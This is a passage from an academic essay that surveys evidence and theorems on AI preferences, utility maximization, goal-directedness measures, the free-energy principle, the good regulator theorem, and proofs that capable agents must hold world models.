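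Chawla and colleagues' statistical test is stricter than a count of cycles. If a model usually chooses i over j and j over k, it must choose i over k at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Nearly every combination of model and task failed. These failures are compatible with the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found, because a model can fail the test without any cycle. A model with a single ranking can also fail if its utilities are noisier for some items than for others, as the formula in *Utility Engineering* allows. Suppose i, j and k have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with a noise variance of 9 for i and 0.5 for the others. The formula then gives j over k 84 per cent of the time but i over k only 74 per cent. Chawla and colleagues rule out a single ranking only where the noise is the same for every item.

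A mixture of rankings often predicted choices better than a single ranking did, but it is less clear that the components are competing values. Fitting OLMo 3 7B's choices about city populations took the equivalent of nearly five rankings. Those questions have correct answers, so some of the rankings may represent different mistakes. Gemma 4 31B's choices took only one ranking for populations, half-lives and the moral dilemmas, but about three for jokes.

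Models did better on other tests. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), transitivity scores ranged from 0.957 for a small Qwen model to a perfect 1.000 for Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's frontier models. Models scored lowest on "independence of irrelevant alternatives", the condition that adding a third option shouldn't change how a model compares the first two. This is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. By contrast, *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reports large inconsistencies when six models estimated, for instance, how much a person would pay for a flight or hotel. These estimates concern someone else's preferences, so they are weak evidence about the models' own, but the inconsistencies matter to anyone who wants an AI to shop for them.

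### From choices to behaviour

All of these tests ask models for an opinion. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) instead made 20 models start on the task they chose. When the tasks were questions from Quora or similar invented ones, more capable models had fewer circular preferences, with a correlation of −0.67, or −0.60 without the six models that most favoured one position on the page. On professional tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be chance. The result for questions is better supported, and it agrees with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that consistency rises with capability. Ajayi and colleagues didn't find this within the GPT-5.4 family, but they tested whether preferences survive a change to one option, which is more demanding than avoiding cycles among fixed options.

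A consistent ranking may also have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities that predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of seven models' held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Judges who didn't know the outcome preferred the work done for a highly ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When models were told to make a strong effort, judges preferred the resulting work 76.8 per cent of the time.

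The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they did respond to some promises of this kind. When winning would fund something harmful, their work beat the version with no sponsor only 40.5 per cent of the time. Preferences may still guide models when they have to choose between actions, as in Wang and colleagues' study. But the experiment is evidence against treating fitted utilities as goals that a model will work to achieve in everything it does.

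Researchers could test Thornley's idea more directly by giving a model a series of exchanges it knows about in advance. They would first look for two options, A and B, where slightly improving A to A-plus doesn't change how often the model chooses it over B. Then they would let the model trade A-plus for B and offer it A in exchange for B. If it often accepted, it would be open to a money pump, since it would end up with A when it could have kept A-plus. If it refused A after giving up A-plus but accepted the same trade at other times, it would be avoiding sure losses in the way Thornley describes, without the complete preferences that expected utility theory requires.

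## Whether calling a system an optimizer rules anything out

Researchers could find inconsistencies in language models' preferences only because they had fixed the options in advance. If people can define the options however they like, any behaviour maximizes some utility function, so predicting that advanced AI will maximize expected utility rules nothing out. This is the most serious objection to a unifying framework, because people can't use a claim that fits every outcome to prepare for what will happen.

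### A utility function for every behaviour

The AI researcher Rohin Shah made this charge in 2018. His argument assigns a utility of 1 to a system's actual history, meaning everything it does from start to finish, and 0 to every other possible history. The system then achieves the highest utility available, so it counts as a perfect maximizer. By this standard, a rock perfectly maximizes lying where it is, and a robot whose motors follow random numbers perfectly maximizes the exact series of twitches it makes. The coffee robot can produce fifteen different series of actions over three moves, if entering Off ends the series, and there is a utility function of this kind for each.

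The utility has to be assigned to the history as a whole. If the robot instead earned a point for each move that fitted its usual habits, and one of those habits was to switch itself off early, a maximizer could break that habit once, stay on and collect more points later.

Shah thought people would probably build goal-directed systems, but for reasons to do with people and training, not because of a theorem about utility. He did not infer that AI will be harmless. Grace, who argued against Shah, uses "goal-directed" to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The twitching robot doesn't meet that definition, although it counts as a utility maximizer.

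Defenders also answer that training would remove odd preferences about histories, because developers reward systems for what they achieve. This is a good reason to expect capable AI to care about outcomes, but it has to be supported by evidence about training.

Calling a system an optimizer also rules out more if we limit what its utilities can depend on. In his toy coherence theorem, Wentworth considers only values placed on the final state. Suppose a robot's last move always takes it to the dock if it is at the counter, and to the counter if it is at the dock. If it cares only about where it ends up, it can't prefer either place. An observer who predicted that it wanted to finish at the counter would be wrong. But a robot that values all final states equally can do anything and still be optimal.

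### The free-energy principle

Neuroscience has a similar dispute about a broader theory. The free-energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed from the mid-2000s, is roughly that anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings will behave as if it were minimizing surprise. The surprise of an observation o is

surprise = −log p(o),

where p(o) is the probability of that observation under the system's own model. A human body "expects" a temperature of about 37 degrees, so 30 degrees would be very surprising. Surprise is often too hard to calculate, and free energy is a more manageable quantity that is never lower than it.

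Active inference applies the idea to action, and is one of the two theories Ngo hopes to unify in his scale-free account of agency. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) describes it as reasoning backwards from the observations an agent prefers to the actions most likely to produce them. The agent also values information. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who has lost their keys at night and first looks under a streetlight, where it will be obvious whether the keys are there.

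This theory represents preferences as probabilities, and anyone can convert utilities into them. The coffee robot's utilities were 1 for the counter, 0.4 for the dock and 0 for Off. Raising e to the power of each utility and dividing by the total gives probabilities of about 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19. Surprise is the negative natural logarithm of probability, so the surprises are about 0.65, 1.25 and 1.65. Each equals 1.65 minus the utility, so a robot that minimizes its average surprise makes the same choices as one that maximizes expected utility. The conversion works for any utility function, including one invented after the fact to fit a rock's behavior.

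Friston accepts that no experiment could refute the free energy principle. He compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which nobody can use to predict the path of a ball without first specifying the forces on it. On this view, scientists should test particular models built on the principle, such as a model of how people move their eyes when searching a picture. This is reasonable, but it means that a successful model is little evidence for the principle, since a failed one wouldn't count against it.

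Critics have three main objections. The oldest is that an animal trying to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Defenders reply that animals expect food, light and movement, so a dark room would soon surprise them. That may be true, but if the only evidence for an animal's expectations is how it behaves, the theory could equally have explained an animal that stayed in the room.

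Another objection concerns the boundary between a system and its surroundings. In statistics, a Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates one part of a model from the rest, so that once the blanket is known, the inside gives no further information about the outside. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues (2022) argued that supporters of the free energy principle shift the term's meaning, without justification, from this feature of a model to a physical boundary such as a cell membrane.

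The third objection is to the derivation from physics. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues (2022) studied simple systems that can be solved exactly. The conditions the derivation requires held only in a narrow range of cases, where the agent and its environment affect each other in the same way. This is rarely true of living things.

### Whether active inference includes expected utility theory

Some supporters of active inference claim that expected utility theory is a special case of it. Da Costa and colleagues say that any reinforcement learning agent meeting their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent "under some implicit prediction and preference models". The word "some" restricts these models as little as it restricts the utility function in the claim that every system maximizes some utility function.

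Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, tested the claim on examples, including two from its supporters. In one, an agent stands at a fork with a reward of 1 down one arm and a penalty of 1 down the other. It has two moves and can't leave an arm once it has entered. It can guess, or use its first move to look at a cue that shows where the reward is. An expected utility maximizer would look at the cue, because guessing has an expected value of 0 and looking leads to a certain reward of 1. Supporters had argued that a maximizer would be indifferent to the cue.

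In the supporters' other example, the agent can leave the wrong arm and collect the reward on its second move. Guessing gives a total reward of 2 or 0 with equal probability, while checking the cue first gives a certain 1. An agent whose utility equals its reward is indifferent between the two. A risk-averse agent whose utility is the square root of its reward values guessing at about 0.71 and checking at 1, so it checks the cue. Economists have used such utility functions for centuries, so the supposed advantage of active inference came from comparing it with an unusually simple version of its rival.

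Kuhn's example is a paraglider choosing between two mountains. One is 1 kilometre high, with a 60 per cent chance of reaching the top, and the other is 1.5 kilometres high, with a 40 per cent chance. Failure is worth nothing. The average height reached is 0.6 kilometres for both, and the outcomes are equally varied, so an active inference agent with preferences based directly on height is indifferent. A paraglider with square-root utility prefers the safer mountain, which has an expected utility of 0.60, compared with 0.49 for the other.

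Supporters could reply that the agent's preferences should reflect its dislike of risk. If they based the preferences on the square roots of the heights, the active inference agent would choose the safer mountain too. But then they would be borrowing a utility function for each agent, which Kuhn finds hard to reconcile with a theory that is supposed to start from physics. If preferences can vary instead of being tied to reward, the theory covers more of expected utility theory but makes fewer definite predictions.

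Kuhn found that the two theories are closer when the expected utility maximizer has limited capacity to deliberate. They then lead to the same choices in Markov decision processes if their preferences match. If the agent sees only part of its situation, the bounded maximizer has an extra reason to keep its possible observations varied. One theory therefore contains the other for simple reward maximizers, but not in general.

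### Optimizers that recover from disturbance

Researchers have also tried to define "optimizer" in a way that excludes many systems. In 2020 the AI researcher Alex Flint proposed a physical criterion, under which an optimizing system tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations into a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a bowl qualifies because it rolls back to the bottom after a push. A satellite in orbit and a rock on flat ground don't qualify, because a push leaves the satellite in a different orbit and the rock stays wherever someone moves it.

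An observer can apply this test without knowing anything about a system's thoughts or utilities. To test the coffee robot, the observer could start it in different places, block its way and see whether it still reaches the counter. Shah's construction wouldn't turn a failure into a pass, because the observer chooses the target and the disturbances before the test.

The criterion still depends on how the observer describes the system. A cup of hot coffee cools to room temperature from almost any starting temperature, and does so again if someone reheats it, so it is an optimizing system when described by its temperature. It isn't one when described by the positions and speeds of all the molecules in the cup and the room, because these don't converge on a small set of configurations. The criterion is also too broad to support predictions about power. A ball in a bowl meets it without acquiring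 resources or resisting removal, so anyone who expects AI to do these things also needs premises about planning and goals.

### Agents, devices and bits

Laurent Orseau and colleagues (2018) compared two explanations of a system's behaviour. In the device explanation, the system follows a fixed rule from inputs to outputs. In the agent explanation, it usually chooses whatever best serves some goal but occasionally acts at random. The observer gives each explanation a starting probability and updates it using Bayes's theorem. Simpler goals get higher starting probabilities, which counts against a goal that merely lists everything the system did.

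Suppose the coffee robot enters ten unfamiliar buildings, each with two doors, only one of which leads to the counter, and it picks the correct door every time. An agent that chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time would have a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, chance of doing this. A device whose rule has nothing to do with the counter would have a chance of about one in a thousand. The evidence therefore favours the agent by more than 350 to 1. But if the correct door was on the left in all ten buildings, a device that always turns left would be certain to pick it every time, and the evidence would favour that device over the agent by nearly 3 to 1.

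MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned a similar idea into a score. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. Their score is the improvement in prediction over chance. For a single kind of decision, it is

score = average of log₂(n × m),

where n is the number of available actions and m is the probability that a goal-based model gives to the action the system actually took. The model gives each action a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the action's expected utility and β is how reliably the system pursues the goal. The observer uses whichever β predicts best, so a clumsy system can still count as having a goal.

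Suppose a mouse can go left or right and chooses the direction of the cheese 90 per cent of the time. The best model gives that direction a probability of 0.9. When the mouse goes towards the cheese, the model gains log₂(2 × 0.9), or 0.85 bits over a coin toss. When it goes the other way, the model loses 2.32 bits. The average is

0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 ≈ 0.53 bits.

If the mouse always went towards the cheese, the score would be 1 bit. If the mouse chose at random, the 90 per cent model would do worse than chance by about 0.74 bits per choice. The best β would then be 0, which makes the model a coin toss and the score 0.

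Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and a system always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect. A mouse that goes away from the cheese 90 per cent of the time also scores 0.53, because "avoid the cheese" predicts its behaviour equally well. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions, so scores on long and short tasks aren't directly comparable.

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure of goal-directedness on a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal beside a cliff while wind sometimes blows it off course. The more often the agent acted at random, the closer its score fell to 0, so calling the agent goal-directed by this measure ruled out purely random behavior.

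### What the observer still chooses

The most important choice is which outcomes count as possible goals. If the candidates include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which repeats Shah's construction. MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would therefore reveal little. If the candidates leave out what the system pursues, the score can be misleadingly low.

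A system may also appear to have a narrower goal than the one its designers used. In another experiment on the grid, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and calculated the best policy for each version. The score for the true goal fell as the task became easier, because success was weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing that goal. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares. An observer who didn't know the true goal might have concluded that it included only those squares.

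Scores also depend on the situations in which people observe the system. In the CoinRun example, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" would score the same throughout training. Moving the coin gives them different scores, so MacDermott and colleagues suggest looking at how a system behaves after such interventions.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that scores for it show only how well a model fits a system. In an example where a mouse looks for cheese, they replace the mouse with a stone, which can't move, or the cheese with a black hole, which the mouse will fall into whichever way it goes. Random behaviour then does as well as the best possible behaviour, so the score is 0. These cases are weak objections to the measure, because a score of 0 correctly indicates that the behaviour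 provides no evidence of a goal.

Their questions about what the goal is are harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, and an experimenter can tell which only by offering alternatives. Adding a second mouse makes this harder, because if one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other can't tell whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The measure assumes a single decision-maker in an environment that doesn't respond strategically, which is a poor description of AI agents working with people and with each other.

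Clark thinks the measure resolves the worry about interpretation by making the interpretation explicit, but stresses that a good fit shows only that behaviour approximately maximizes some objective, not that this objective is the agent's own. Kiefer's discussion of a theory called the maximum occupancy principle shows how much an objective that fits an agent's behaviour can differ from the agent's own. Agents that follow this principle have no task or preferred outcomes and only try to keep their future actions and states as varied as possible, yet in simulations they look goal-directed. They avoid states such as death because those would end the variety, and an observer could easily mistake this for a wish to survive.

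### Measuring ability and beliefs separately

A system may fail because it isn't trying or because it lacks the ability to succeed, and a score based on performance alone can't distinguish the two. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) addresses this by estimating a model's relevant abilities, then comparing its performance with what it could have achieved by using them fully. A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

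One of their tasks is to build a tall tower from blocks of different heights. Suppose random building produces towers of 20 centimetres on average, and a model's skill at measuring blocks would allow it to reach 50. If its towers average 35, it scores 0.5, because 35 is halfway between the random average and what the model is capable of. A model with poorer measuring skills could score 1 with shorter towers. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated the model's abilities, so some of the method's mistakes can be detected from its scores.

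Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also looked inside the system. They asked gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to find its way through grids with walls. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the now useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves went towards the key. They suggest it had learned from games to associate keys with progress. "Reach the goal square" therefore described its behaviour well but incompletely.

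They then trained a separate network, called a probe, to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. The resulting maps were blurry but usually placed the model and its goal within about two squares of their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed map. This suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

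The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Two of the four possible moves often lead closer to a goal, so even a wrong map would make some mistakes look sensible by chance. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed map did, by about 87 per cent to 82. The map did better when the researchers considered several possible positions for the model and its goal, but this also gives any move more chances to count as correct. The model's choices changed only when the researchers altered its internal activity at every layer at once, not at a single layer, so they haven't yet shown that the model uses the information they decoded.

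Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical of such probes. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. This shows that the same task can leave very different traces, but it is little evidence about probes of a single model's activity, the kind Arghal and colleagues used.

### How far the two warning signs apply

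The claim that advanced AI will maximize some utility function fits any outcome if there are no limits on that function. The free-energy principle also fits any outcome, as Friston more or less accepts. But the claim that a particular system will steer towards a stated outcome despite stated disturbances rules some outcomes out. People who forecast catastrophe usually have something like this more specific claim in mind, so they can't support it by citing the generality of the claim about utility functions.

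The sign "no independent measurement" still applies, though less strongly than it did to Zeeman's attractors. To compute their score, MacDermott and colleagues infer the goal from the same choices that it is meant to explain. Observers can reduce the problem by fitting a goal to some of a system's choices and using it to predict others in changed surroundings. Separate tests of ability also help, and probes may eventually provide evidence that doesn't come from behaviour. These methods have so far worked mainly on grids and blocks. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to work on the subject, still lists among the field's needs definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure those of an AI system.

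## Whether capable agents must model the world

Researchers would have a better chance of measuring an AI system's beliefs if they knew that capable systems must have them. A 1970 theorem from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, seemed to guarantee that they do. But the theorem is much weaker than its paper's title suggests, and since 2021 several researchers have tried to prove something closer to the title.

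### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that anyone who designs a regulator, such as a control tower for an airport, has to model the system it regulates, a step designers had treated as optional. From this they concluded that a brain must learn by building models of its surroundings.

In their set-up, a system is in some state, a regulator responds, and the two together determine an outcome. Regulation succeeds if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, Shannon's measure of how unpredictable they are. Suppose half of all mornings are cold and half are mild, and an office is comfortable if the heating is on when it is cold and off when it is mild. A controller that always sets the heating this way produces the same outcome every morning, so the entropy is 0. If it instead turned the heating on at random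 on half of the cold mornings, the office would be comfortable three quarters of the time and chilly the rest, and the entropy would be 0.81 bits.

The proof generalizes this example. If a regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes, it could always choose the response whose outcome is already more common. That would lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator might still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby count this as unnecessary complexity. Without that randomness, the regulator has exactly one response to each state of the system, which is all they mean by calling it a model.

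This sense of "model" is so weak that a regulator can satisfy it by ignoring the system. Suppose the office gets a better ventilation system that keeps it comfortable whenever the heating is on, whatever the weather. A controller that never turns the heating off has exactly one response to each kind of morning, and its outcome never varies. It therefore counts as a model of the weather, although nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* concludes that the theorem is a neat result about entropy but shows little about models. It also describes a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit, which is an excellent regulator by the entropy criterion because the temperature hardly varies.

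The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state. An ordinary thermostat doesn't, because it measures the room's temperature and not the weather outside. Conant and Ashby regarded this kind of control as inferior because the regulator responds only after something has gone wrong. They note that a cow in a stream of icy air does better, because its skin senses the cold and its body produces more heat before its blood has cooled.

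After listing many possible definitions of a model, Conant and Ashby acknowledged that one might seem able to make almost any claim, including the one in their title, and "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions". They still thought their own definition was worth stating. But their paper, which has more than 1,700 citations, clearly shifts between meanings of "model", because its abstract and its discussion of the brain rely on the ordinary sense of the word.

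Control engineers have a narrower result that holds up better, called the internal model principle. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) describes it, a controller that perfectly cancels a certain class of disturbances must contain a copy of whatever generates them. For example, a cruise control that holds exactly the set speed on any steady slope has to keep a running total of its past errors, which settles at the level needed to offset the slope. The principle is precise, but its full-strength version covers only linear systems.

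### Two ways to repair it

Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, called the 1970 paper's title and summary possibly the most misleading he had seen in mathematics. He adds conditions under which a regulator must store a model. The regulator receives information in two rounds and must choose what to store from the first before it receives its task in the second. Storing information takes resources, so the regulator keeps as little as it can while still making optimal decisions.

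Suppose the coffee robot gets a clue each morning about whether the staff will meet in the kitchen or the lobby. If its only task is to go to the likelier room, it only needs to remember which room that is. It should go to the kitchen whether the chance of a meeting there is 60 per cent or 80 per cent. Now suppose that on some days serving a meeting in the lobby is worth twice as much as serving one in the kitchen. At 80 per cent, the kitchen is still better, with an expected value of 0.8 against 0.4 for the lobby. At 60 per cent, the lobby is better, with 0.8 against 0.6 for the kitchen. The robot now has to remember which of the two clues it saw. If the possible tasks are varied enough that any two different sets of probabilities call for different actions on some task, the robot has to store the exact probability of each possible state, given what it has seen. Because it must also keep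 its memory use to a minimum, it stores nothing else.

That is a model in the ordinary sense, but the theorem covers only regulators that are exactly optimal and waste no memory. One reader of the essay concluded that neural networks trained on complex tasks will provably build and use models of their environments, at least under plausible conditions. Nobody has shown that trained networks meet the theorem's conditions, even approximately, so this inference repeats part of the original mistake.

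Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They made the theorem apply to every good regulator by treating the model as an observer's interpretation. They call a regulator good if it and its environment have a set of joint states, all acceptable, that the two never leave once they are in it.

Suppose a heater turns on when a room falls below 20 degrees and off when it rises above 22, and the temperature changes by at most one degree between checks. Once the heater is working normally, the room is between 19 and 22 degrees whenever the heater is on, and between 20 and 23 whenever it is off. An observer can say that the heater "believes" the temperature is in the first range when it is on and in the second when it is off. These beliefs change consistently as readings come in, and they always imply that the room is at an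 acceptable temperature. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can attribute such beliefs to any good regulator, because the beliefs restate the set of states that the regulator and its environment never leave.

This generality means that even a doorstop has a model. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the belief attributed to it never changes, however complicated the building around it. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose attributed beliefs would change with each clue. They accept that the doorstop's model is trivial, and use such cases to explain why researchers have been able to build simple robots that perform tasks with no apparent model. "Every good regulator has a model" therefore applies to any regulator. To learn about a particular system, an observer has to ask how much its attributed beliefs depend on what it has sensed, and Virgo and colleagues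 don't yet have a way to measure that.

By another definition, from Ruffini, a regulator has a model of the world if knowing the regulator's program shortens the description of the world's program. If switching on the regulator makes the world's output much simpler, the two programs are unlikely to share only a little information. The probability roughly halves with each bit by which the shared information falls short of the simplification, so a ten-bit shortfall makes it about a thousand times smaller. This result doesn't assume linearity, but it does assume that short programs are more likely than long ones. It is also hard to test, because no algorithm can find the length of the shortest description in every case.

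### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues start from an agent's competence, which researchers can measure. They don't require the agent to be optimal, use memory efficiently or have consistent preferences. They define a world model as estimates, with bounded error, of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

The goals in their theorem are conditions that an agent has to meet now, at the next step or eventually. A goal may consist of several conditions in a fixed order, and its depth is the number of conditions. It may also allow alternatives, as when a maintenance robot can succeed either by repairing a machine through a series of steps or by finding an engineer. The agent's failure rate, δ, is the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible rate on any goal up to a given depth. If δ is 0.1 and the best policy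 would succeed 80 per cent of the time, the agent succeeds at least 72 per cent of the time.

Besides the conditions discussed earlier in connection with the coffee robot's permanent Off state, the environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent must not choose actions at random.

The earlier choice was between at least nine successful trips and at most eight. To learn a probability, the observer repeats this choice with every possible dividing line and notes where the robot changes its answer. The robot commits to an answer with its first action, then keeps returning to the dock and setting out again until it has made the required number of attempts.

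Suppose each trip has a 50 per cent chance of success and the robot has to make 25 attempts. It bets on more than 5 successes rather than at most 5, and on at most 20 rather than more than 20. With a failure rate of at most 0.1, it has to switch when the dividing line is at 12 or 13, because switching anywhere else would lower its chance of winning a bet by far more than a tenth. Dividing the switching point by 25 gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52 for the chance of success. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch anywhere from 11 to 14, giving an estimate between 0.44 and 0.56.

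The theorem guarantees that

error ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where p is the true probability and n is the depth of the goals. Each attempt adds two conditions, getting back to the dock and then succeeding or failing, and the opening commitment adds one, so 25 attempts make a goal of depth 51. If p is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 at depth 51 and about 0.0105 at depth 5,001. The guarantee at depth 51 is about five times looser than the actual worst case in the example, because the formula has to hold for every probability, depth and failure rate.

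Task length matters more than reliability in this formula. At depth 5,001, an agent that achieved just a tenth of the best possible success rate would still reveal a probability of 0.5 to within about 0.032. It seems an agent can't manage very long tasks, even unreliably, without a good deal of information about how its environment works.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an event's true probability p is 0.001, the error at depth 51 with a failure rate of 0.1 could be as much as 0.0067, more than six times the true value. So a very competent agent could still know little about unlikely accidents, which are often what people most want a model to predict.

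### The test with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to only a few states. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to make more capable agents. They then used a simplified version of their procedure to extract a model from each agent's choices.

None of the agents met the theorem's condition. At every amount of training and every goal depth, the agent failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The extracted models were still accurate on average as long as the agents' average regret was low. Their average error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the depth the agents could handle, as in the formula.

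This is better evidence than most theories of agency have, because the researchers checked a case where one of their assumptions failed. But they built the environment to satisfy all their other assumptions, and they knew its true probabilities. Anyone applying the method to a language model working in an office would first have to decide what the states are, and there would be far too many to ask about one by one.

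Richens and colleagues also infer a limit on AI. If general competence requires an accurate model, then training a general agent is at least as hard as learning how its environment works, and nobody can guarantee good performance on long tasks where the environment is too complex to learn. This forecast is falsifiable, unlike the claim that every regulator has a model. The competence condition also rules out the doorstop and any agent that acts purely at random, since both would fail the tasks.

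### Why short-sighted agents need no model

The coffee robot shows why agents that care only about the result of their next action are an exception. To try to be at the counter after one move, the robot only has to know which move is most likely to get it there. It makes the same choice whether the chances are 90 and 60 per cent or 50 and 10 per cent, so an observer can't put useful limits on the probabilities from its choice.

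This also explains where the good regulator theorem of 1970 went wrong. The theorem concerns a single response to a single state, where a fixed habit can work as well as knowledge. In longer tasks, the size of the probabilities matters because the agent has to compare plans that may fail at several points.

### Random choices and hidden states

Many trained systems choose partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Santiago Cifuentes extends the theorem to such agents if their failure rate is below one half. The proof needs this limit because an agent that chose between two opposite bets by tossing a coin would always achieve at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing.

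Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Suppose the robot can bet either on one successful trip or on a run of failures. If the robot is optimal and prefers three failures in a row to one success, but one success to four failures in a row, the chance of success must be between about 0.28 and 0.32. Two choices establish this range, and the robot never has to consider long lists of alternatives.

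Cifuentes points out that, oddly, the goals in the extension to hidden states still refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. A robot that can't tell any of the rooms apart could complete the required trips by wandering at random, and would need its knowledge of the probabilities only for the opening bet. If the goals referred only to what the robot can observe, the same robot could be optimal without knowing anything about the building.

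Nayebi deals with this by asking agents to bet on what they will observe. A world model is then whatever lets an agent predict its observations after a given series of actions. Nayebi also replaces the worst failure rate with average regret, so a few complete failures no longer make the guarantee worthless. In a fully observed environment, with 2,500 attempts and an average regret of 1 per cent, Nayebi's formula limits the average error to about 0.05 plus a term inversely proportional to the number of attempts.

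When an agent sees only part of its environment, its answers to yes-or-no bets may not show what probabilities it assigns, even if every answer is correct. An agent that bets on rain might think rain has a 55 per cent chance or a 95 per cent chance. Nayebi proves that two environments can call for the same answer to every such bet and still have different probabilities. The remedy is to offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds. Suppose the lottery's chance of winning rises from 5 to 95 per cent in steps of 10 percentage points. If the agent still prefers the event when the lottery's chance is 65 per cent but prefers the lottery at 75 per cent, its estimate is about 70 per cent. With ten such questions and an average regret of 1 per cent, the typical error is at most 0.15.

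Nayebi also proves that such agents need memory. Suppose the coffee robot is facing a closed door, and the chance that someone is behind it is either 80 per cent or 20 per cent, depending on what the robot saw an hour ago. If the robot's memory doesn't separate the two histories, it has to make the same bet after both, so it is right half the time on average. The best possible rate is 80 per cent, so the robot loses three eighths of what it could achieve. An agent with low regret on bets like this one must remember which history occurred.

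### What the theorems leave out

These theorems imply only that an agent must make the distinctions its tasks test, so good performance on programming tests doesn't guarantee that a model has accurate information about people or about what happens after its release. To use the theorems to show that it does, researchers would have to show that success at its tasks depends on those things and that the model performs the tasks well.

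Nayebi proves that an observer can recover how likely a trip is to succeed, but generally not whether a particular trip that failed would have succeeded by another route. Even an accurate world model can leave that question open, because answering it requires knowing what caused the failure and whether the same cause would have affected the other route.

For fully observed environments, Nayebi also assumes that every state is reachable from every other, to rule out "permanently isolated regions". Those results therefore conflict with the power-seeking theorems over permanent shutdown, as Richens and colleagues' theorem does. The results for partly observed environments don't assume reachability, because their bets concern only the next few observations and the agent never has to return to where it started. They may be the best place to start when applying both kinds of theorem to one machine.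 An agent could be tested on what it predicts will follow shutdown, although it would have to make the bet before being shut down.

Nayebi has also suggested in a forum post that these results bear on consciousness. An agent that predicts the effects of its actions needs some model of itself, and Nayebi thinks a sufficiently capable agent may therefore be conscious. Nayebi states in the post that the step from internal structure to consciousness is unproven. The theorems don't support that step, since they concern only what information an agent needs to perform well.

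### Whether models converge on shared representations

If tasks determine what an agent must represent, two agents with the same tasks might end up with similar internal representations. Nayebi proves a version of this for agents that have almost no regret on the same tasks and store only the distinctions those tasks require. Any two such agents must have identical memories, except for how the contents are labelled.

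In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues had made a much broader claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They proposed that as AI models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learns from pictures and another from text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review of this work, also applies the idea to brains. Nayebi's theorem doesn't imply the hypothesis, because models trained on pictures and models trained on text have different tasks, and nobody has shown that they store only what they need.

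A representation is the list of numbers that a network produces internally for a given input. To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers use pictures with captions. In one local measure, they find the ten other pictures whose representations are closest to each picture's, do the same for its caption, and count how many picture-caption pairs appear in both sets. A global measure, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the pattern of similarities among all the items.

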